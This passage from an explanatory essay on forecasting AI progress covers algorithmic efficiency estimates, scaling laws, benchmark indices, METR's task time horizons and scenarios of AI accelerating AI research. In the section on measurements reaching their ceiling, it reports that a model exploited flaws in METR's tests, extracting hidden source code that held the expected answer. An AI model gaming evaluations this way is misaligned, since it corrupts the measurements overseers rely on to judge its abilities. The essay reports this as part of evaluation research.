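A more basic problem is that the formula treats all laboratories' methods as equally good in any given year. In reality, some laboratories are ahead, and laboratories choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good methods let laboratories use less data, the fit overestimates progress.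 In simulations using the 2024 study's dataset sizes and dates, a true gain of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between data and the hidden quality of methods was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

Whitfill also found a sign that the bias makes progress look too fast. The study calculates the rate of progress by dividing the yearly improvement by β, the exponent for data. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, but the study's fit gave about 0.04. A β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Correcting the whole estimate this way would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and reduce the total gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

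Whitfill called this very much a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, still thought it potentially devastating. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho also gave a comparison that makes such slow progress hard to believe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores substantially higher on MMLU. Ho inferred from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores that efficiency had grown two- to fivefold a year.

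### Testing the improvements one by one

Experiments avoid the bias that Whitfill described, because the experimenter chooses the method and the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual improvements. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

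| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising each layer's input instead of its output | 1.87× |
| Using the AdamW optimiser instead of a simpler one | 1.67× |
| Encoding the position of words by rotation instead of by fixed waves | 1.44× |
| Using a newer activation function (the step that makes each layer non-linear) | 1.17× |
| Changing how the learning rate falls during training | Less than 1.05× |

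The improvements also overlapped. The researchers compared a modern transformer with a "retro" one that used four components from around 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted difference of 3.55-fold, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. Between a modern transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, the predicted difference was 21.7-fold and the measured difference was 7.9-fold. The researchers compared measuring each gain separately to putting a *Model T* engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a *Model T*, so the test would exaggerate how much engines alone have improved.

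They then added estimates from other research for improvements they could not easily test. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might contribute a factor of 2. Better datasets might contribute 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens 1.6:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

That leaves a factor of about 290 between the small-scale total and 22,000.

### An advantage that grows with compute

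Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training networks of different sizes. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, as the part that no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the rest. For modern transformers the remaining loss fell as compute to the power −0.093, and for LSTMs as compute to the power −0.067. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to:

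C^(0.093 / 0.067) ≈ C^1.39

The transformer's gain over the LSTM is proportional to C^0.39, where C is compute, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The gain was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, and extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77-fold. By contrast, the modern and retro transformers had almost the same exponent, so the improvements made since 2017 gave about the same small gain at every scale tested.

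At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the total as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's proportions of parameters and data | 352 |
| Moving from Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| All other improvements they included | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The reconstruction's total is 6.5 times lower than the 22,000 estimated from published models. Better data, better tokenisation and many small improvements could account for the difference. The yearly rates over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 are close, with a 2.1-fold annual gain from the reconstruction and 2.5-fold from the 22,000 estimate.

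The factor of 3.7 should be about 2.4, because the paper used DeepMind's original constants for the Chinchilla formula instead of those that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. The total stays the same, because the researchers compared LSTMs with well-proportioned transformers and then divided out the effect of the proportions. The factor due to the transformer itself therefore rises from 352 to about 550, which strengthens their main conclusion.

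The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the estimate for 2023 lies five orders of magnitude beyond them. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% narrower or wider than measured, with performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far more effort on scaling transformers than LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But both networks read only 128 tokens at a time. Kaplan's team had found that LSTMs fall behind later in a passage, so longer passages would probably have favoured transformers even more.

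### Why the reference model matters

When an advantage grows with compute, efficiency can appear to rise without anyone inventing anything. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with 4.1 times as much compute, the average yearly increase for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its gain over an LSTM grows about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. The table starts from an arbitrary 100-fold advantage over the LSTM:

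| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100× | 2× |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163× | 2× |
| 2 | 17 | 266× | 2× |
| 3 | 69 | 433× | 2× |
| 4 | 283 | 706× | 2× |
| 5 | 1,160 | 1,150× | 2× |

Analysts find exponential progress if they use the LSTM as the reference and none if they use the ordinary transformer. Both measurements are correct, but the growing gain over the LSTM doesn't help a developer who stopped using LSTMs years ago.

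The gain at a fixed, small scale is also much lower than the headline figures. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in about a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from Moore's law in ten years.

### The role of data

In his 2026 post, Ho largely accepted that his earlier estimate had mixed new inventions with the growing value of old ones, but he was less sure that this explained everything. He noted that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain but an advantage that depends on scale can't.

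Ho compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to account for that. He thought most of the gain came from better data. Developers had moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully processed text, much of it written by other models, and were spending billions of dollars on data.

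In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. By the usual measure, that is an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. But this measure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and distillation cannot by itself produce a model better than any that exists. A forecaster who includes distilled models may therefore overestimate how quickly the frontier will advance.

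*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The move to transformers cannot explain any of this fall, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Better data and inventions made after 2023 may account for much of the difference from Gundlach's study, which ends that year. But GPT-2's loss is now a modest target, and the figure suggests that a lot of progress would have happened without larger training runs.

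### Estimates from benchmarks

Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different data, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

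**score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, the fit can place all the models on one scale, even those with no benchmark in common. The fit uses no information about dates or compute, so the researchers could use it to study how the compute needed for a given capability had changed.

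Their main method gave a 6-fold gain per year, with 95% intervals from 2-fold to 50-fold across families of models. A simpler regression gave 20-fold, with an interval of 7-fold to 40-fold. Comparing similarly capable models directly gave a central estimate of 10-fold, but individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold.

Comparing two models directly can easily give the wrong rate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. The compute differed because the two companies had made different choices at about the same time. Treating that difference as a month of progress would imply a 240-million-fold gain in a year.

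The benchmark-based rates are higher than the 2.8-fold found for loss, partly because they include some gains from training after the initial text-prediction stage. They may also be inflated if developers train models to do well on the tests. Ho's best guess for all kinds of training in 2026 was a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Even the low end exceeds the 1.3-fold that Cotra assumed, but the range is still very wide for forecasting. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute would grow between 10-fold and 250-fold a year, and a millionfold gap would close in two and a half to six years.

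### What happens if compute stops growing

Most forecasts multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency, which treats the two as independent. The product may still be roughly right if compute keeps growing at its past rate, because the measured efficiency gain already includes whatever larger training runs contributed. If compute growth slows, part of the efficiency gain slows with it, and these forecasts will be too high.

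Gundlach's figures allow a rough estimate of how much efficiency gains depended on growing compute. Total efficiency rose from about 77 times that of an LSTM at 2017 compute levels to 3,360 times at 2023 levels, or 88% a year. If compute had stayed at its 2017 level, the transformer's advantage would have stayed at about 77-fold, Chinchilla's proportions would have added almost nothing, and the other improvements would have multiplied efficiency by 2.6 at most. Efficiency would then have risen no more than 17% a year. At that rate, another tenfold gain would have taken more than fourteen years, but a forecaster who expected 88% growth to continue would have predicted it in under four.

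This example leaves out data, which may matter more now than it did then. A shortage of compute could also slow the search for new methods. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments, and a method that does worse than others at small scale might do better in larger runs that nobody has the compute to try.

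### Davidson's reply

The question matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster while the supply of chips stays nearly constant. Many models of this process depend on a ratio:

**r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort**

If r is high enough, progress accelerates. Otherwise it slows as new ideas become harder to find. If past growth in efficiency depended on larger training runs, estimates of r are too high for a period when compute stays constant. Ho thought this made an explosion less likely, though still possible.

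Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agreed about the direction of the bias but argued that it is probably small. The size of the bias depends on how long a period the measurement covers. In his hypothetical example, mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain when researchers discover it and a 4-fold gain after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Over the whole period, most of the gain comes from added compute.

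An AI company, he guessed, compares each leading model with its predecessor. Suppose it trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates from its scaling curves that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model:

10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

To remove the bias, the company would estimate how well the 2026 methods would perform with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the older methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that performance, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5. The adjustment lowers the estimate from 3.3 to 2.5, a much smaller change than the difference between 4 and 1.1.

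Davidson's numbers are invented, but Gundlach's exponents support the reasoning. A threefold increase in compute raises the transformer's gain over an LSTM by a factor of 3^0.39, or about 1.5. So even in a year when developers made a change as important as the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the bias would be moderate. In later years both the old and the new model would be transformers, so the comparison would no longer count the growing advantage over LSTMs.

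This answers the objection for measurements made model by model, but not for estimates that span a decade, such as the 22,000-fold gain. Davidson also does not know how AI companies calculate their figures, and he asked them to publish the comparison at constant compute. Even a correct value of r would not show whether researchers could keep finding improvements without larger experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues asked how much each advance in AI speeds up the research that produces the next one. In their model, progress accelerates without more labour or compute if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and it is rising.

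### Cheaper to train and cheaper to use

The price customers pay for a given level of performance has fallen faster, by most estimates, than the compute needed to train a model to that level. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

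The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Prices also depend on profit margins, the cost of chips, and how much of the companies' losses investors will cover. Hans Gundlach also led *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The study then limited the data to open models to reduce the effect of competition, divided out the fall in hardware prices, and attributed the remaining gain of about threefold a year to algorithms.

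The price of a given level of performance can fall even when reaching it takes more training compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Running this model takes half as much compute per token, but training it takes about 30% more compute in total. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to use the 13-fold rate in a formula for training compute.

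The price trend also depends on what the buyer is paying for. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. After adjusting for quality, prices fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026, much more slowly than the lowest price of reaching a fixed score. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models that reason at length before answering used more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token.

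## 2024 to 2026: Reasoning models, task length and limits on compute

By 2024 forecasters could multiply growth in training compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency and follow a single number, effective compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built a widely read forecast on it. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) counted the orders of magnitude between one generation of models and the next. By his estimate, GPT-4 had 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2. He expected a similar increase by the end of 2027:

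0.5 (more compute) + 0.5 (better algorithms) ≈ 1 order of magnitude a year, or almost 5 from March 2023 to December 2027

Aschenbrenner also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for instance by giving it tools or time to work through a problem. He translated effective compute into ability by comparing models to schoolchildren. He thought GPT-2 was about as able as a preschooler and GPT-4 about as able as a bright high-school student, and that another jump of that size might produce a model that could do an AI researcher's job. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

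His growth rates have held up. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4, an increase of about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress mostly range from threefold to tenfold a year, or 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude. The comparison with schoolchildren is much weaker. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal intervals, as the Celsius scale does, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, there is no reason to expect equal jumps in compute to produce equal jumps in ability.

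### The slowdown reports of 2024

Within months, reports from inside the laboratories seemed to contradict Aschenbrenner. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

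The scaling laws predict roughly this pattern, in which a smaller increase in compute brings a smaller improvement. GPT-4 used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3. If GPT-4.5's chips ran at 35% of their peak speed, Epoch AI's estimates of their number and the length of the run imply only 5 to 24 times GPT-4's compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 68-fold increase removes about half of the loss that compute can remove, and a further 5- to 24-fold increase removes 25 to 43% of the remainder. So the reports were not good evidence that the scaling laws had failed. They did show that people inside the companies found the returns disappointing for the money, a separate problem that the formula had always implied.

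### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

OpenAI had already released o1, a model that used compute differently, in September 2024. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it by giving it problems to attempt and reinforcing the reasoning that led to good answers. This training works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

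OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) included two charts in which o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with the logarithm of compute, one for reinforcement learning and one for the length of the model's reasoning. On the 2024 competition, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. o1 solved 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. These last two gains, of 9 and 10 percentage points, each took more than ten times as many attempts as the previous result.

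The philosopher Toby Ord argued that charts with a logarithmic axis for compute make the gains from extra compute look better than they are, because a straight line on such a chart means that costs rise exponentially for steady gains. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles, the model scored 75.7% at one setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The developer pays for training once, but long reasoning adds a cost every time the model is used.

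In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare the effects of more compute for reasoning and more compute for reinforcement learning. With 100 times as much compute for reasoning, o1's score on the competition rose from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. By this comparison, a gain that takes a hundredfold increase in reasoning takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. One reason reinforcement learning needs so much compute is that the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on whether one answer was right, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction for every token.

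Ord also thought that the early gains had required unusually little additional compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. If it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch charts for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached about that point by July 2025, so further increases would leave less compute for everything else it wanted to train.

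The evidence from 2025 partly supports Ord. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress that year. By August he judged progress on software tasks to be perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. But Roodman and Bye found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls 13-fold each year. At that rate, an answer that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in about 1.8 years (log(100) / log(13)). The objection about cost is therefore strongest against forecasts of only a year or two.

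The faster progress was also limited to some kinds of task. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Loss on ordinary text does not measure these gains well because they come after pretraining, so forecasters needed a measure of the work a model could finish.

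### How METR measures task length

Most of them adopted the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires people with about five years' relevant experience, on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If nobody succeeds, or nobody has tried, a researcher estimates the length. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

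For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates success to task length:

**chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same fit gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

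**horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)**

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, values close to those METR found for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026:

| Chance of success | Length of task for a human expert |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 1.2 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 20% | 121 hours |

A model with a 12-hour horizon is therefore far from reliable on tasks that take a person an hour. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

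METR compares agents with a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. An employee who knows the code well may finish the same task much sooner, so an 8-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a typical employee's day of work.

### From seven months to four

METR estimated in March 2025 that models' time horizons were doubling every seven months. The leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

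| Period and task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, old suite | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023, old suite | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Since 2023, new suite | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024, old suite | 109 days | 10× |
| Since 2024, new suite | 89 days | 17× |

The new tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 from about five and a half months to just over four. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, and both changes made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

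The forecast depends heavily on which row is used. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite, almost exactly five doublings short of a 167-hour working month. Models would reach a month-long horizon by July 2028 at the rate since 2019, by September 2027 at the new suite's rate since 2023, and by February 2027 at its rate since 2024.

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement. GPT-4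 started at about 3.5 minutes, so every trend that begins in 2023 includes this easy stretch.

The easy stretch cannot explain all of the fast growth, because growth stayed fast past it. The time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both past that stretch, doubling about every 113 days. Two models are weak evidence for a growth rate, but they do not suggest a return to doubling every seven months.

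### The measurements reach their ceiling

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had exaggerated the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite had few tasks that the model could not do. At one doubling every 131 days, time horizons would take about 16 months to grow from 5.3 to 66 hours.

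METR also examined how much other reasonable choices would change the result, and a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the effect of people who tried a task and failed:

| Choice or source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
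| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most models |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28 to 47% higher |

As Kwa and colleagues had argued, most errors of this kind do not change the growth rate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and distort the growth rate too. The trend is thus fairly robust to errors in timing people but not to the choice of tasks, as the January revision had shown.

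METR warned on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The results were consistent with the trend. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

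Cheating also made horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts, so it partly reflected how well METR had secured its tests.

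### Work that a program cannot mark

METR replaced much of this evidence on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon has doubled about every 3.6 months, or grown about tenfold a year, on both the old tasks and a new set. The new set includes much longer tasks, which answers the complaint that the suite had become too easy.

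The models did worse where the work called for judgement. In one test they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now perform "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year ago. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but either way the models have improved and are not yet much help. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

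OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar difference. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs the models. On METR's tests, GPT-5 had reached a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours by August 2025. If the two kinds of task are at all comparable, the agents' performance on OpenAI's real work in late 2026 was similar to GPT-5's on METR's tests more than a year earlier.

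Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is far larger. METR's suite could no longer measure the best models, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on other benchmarks and compared these estimates with data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. The estimated frontier in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of 12 minutes for internal work.

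A 33-fold difference is five doublings. If real work followed the same trend, it would lag by five times 3.6 months, or a year and a half, which would delay a forecast without overturning it. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations require, but that evidence covers only four months at one company.

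The 80% figure also exaggerates the difference. If a fifth of the tasks that employees assign are impossible or badly described, a model can reach 80% only by completing all the others, however short the tasks are. Naam acknowledges the objection about impossible tasks. Because the fitted curves are shallow, a 12-minute horizon at 80% is also compatible with a success rate near 50% on tasks of two to four hours.

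### One index, and a test on real work

Benchmarks that no longer distinguish between the best models can still be useful in combination. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines them using Ho and colleagues' method, which lets Epoch AI add a harder benchmark without rebuilding the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164, so the overall ranking depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes.

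Epoch AI then compared the index with its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. The next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, and none met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index.

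Models that score 65% on a grading scheme have not necessarily done 65% of the job, because an employer who has to get a report repaired before using it may save little time. The tests come from one small research organisation, but they are closer than most benchmarks to the question that forecasters of transformative AI have to answer.

### A trend without a threshold

The time horizon is in units that anyone understands, which makes it tempting to read a threshold straight off the scale. Kwa and colleagues chose one working month. Other forecasters use a year or more. Starting from 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's older suite could measure reliably:

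| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |
| Five working years (10,000 hours) | 9.3 | 33 months | 65 months |

At the faster rate, choosing a task horizon of five years instead of a month moves the date by less than two years. This is a great improvement on the biological anchors, where the threshold alone could move the date by decades. But the table covers only tasks like METR's, and a model with a five-year horizon on programming tests might still be unable to do a job that depends on judgement, on other people or on results that take months to appear. People also rarely do a five-year project as a single task, and METR would find it hard to time them on one.

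### How AI 2027 turns the trend into dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. Its forecast of programming ability starts from METR's trend but has each doubling take less time than the last. In one of its charts, each takes 15% less. If the first takes four months, the total time for n doublings is:

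**4 × (1 − 0.85ⁿ) / 0.15 months**

Ten doublings take 21 months, compared with 40 at a constant rate. As the number of doublings grows, the total time approaches a limit of 26.7 months, so on this curve the horizon becomes infinite in a little over two years. The authors' reason is that longer tasks may need fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few extra skills to manage a two-year one.

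The forecast depends heavily on the assumed 15%. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, ten doublings would take 32 months and infinitely many would take 80. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Doubling has sped up since, as *AI 2027* supposed, but the data so far would also fit a one-time gain from reinforcement learning.

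The AI Futures Model, first published in December 2025, replaced this method. It uses the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute would produce an AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers, then calculates how much such an AI would speed up research. Faster programming produces more experiments, and a second skill, "research taste", determines how much researchers learn from each. Both raise algorithmic efficiency, which raises effective compute and improves the AI again. This feedback loop resembles Davidson's but uses task length instead of the biological anchors.

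The first version put full automation of programming about three years later than the *AI 2027* models had, mostly because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then was lower. Naam writes that the team's latest updates still project very rapid progress fairly soon.

### Evidence that the feedback has begun

Whether these models hold depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at the question so far. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reports its findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, as measured by Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities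 index. It attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI.

Training compute is not growing twice as fast, so algorithms have to make up the difference. Suppose compute adds 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms add 1:

0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7, and twice that is 3.4

3.4 − 0.7 = 2.7

Algorithms would have to improve 2.7 times as fast, within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Improving algorithms requires experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the speed-up in algorithms at 2 to 3 times and the increase in labour at 4 to 9 times. Because the easy improvements are made first, keeping up the pace takes more labour every month, and Cotra settled on an increase in labour of roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.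 Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders cannot examine the evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lewis's objection also applies here. If a point on the index doesn't always represent the same improvement, "twice as fast" partly reflects how the scale was built. Staff reports are also weak evidence. In an early 2026 METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR gave reasons to doubt even that.

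Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between performance on work that a computer can check and work that it can't. METR's November results are consistent with such a chasm, though the improvement in evaluation design suggests that models are also getting better at work that a computer can't check. The main disagreement is over whether automating the checkable part of AI research is enough to speed up the rest. If choosing experiments and waiting for their results takes most of the time, even instant programming will speed up research only to a limited extent.

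### Chips, power, money and data

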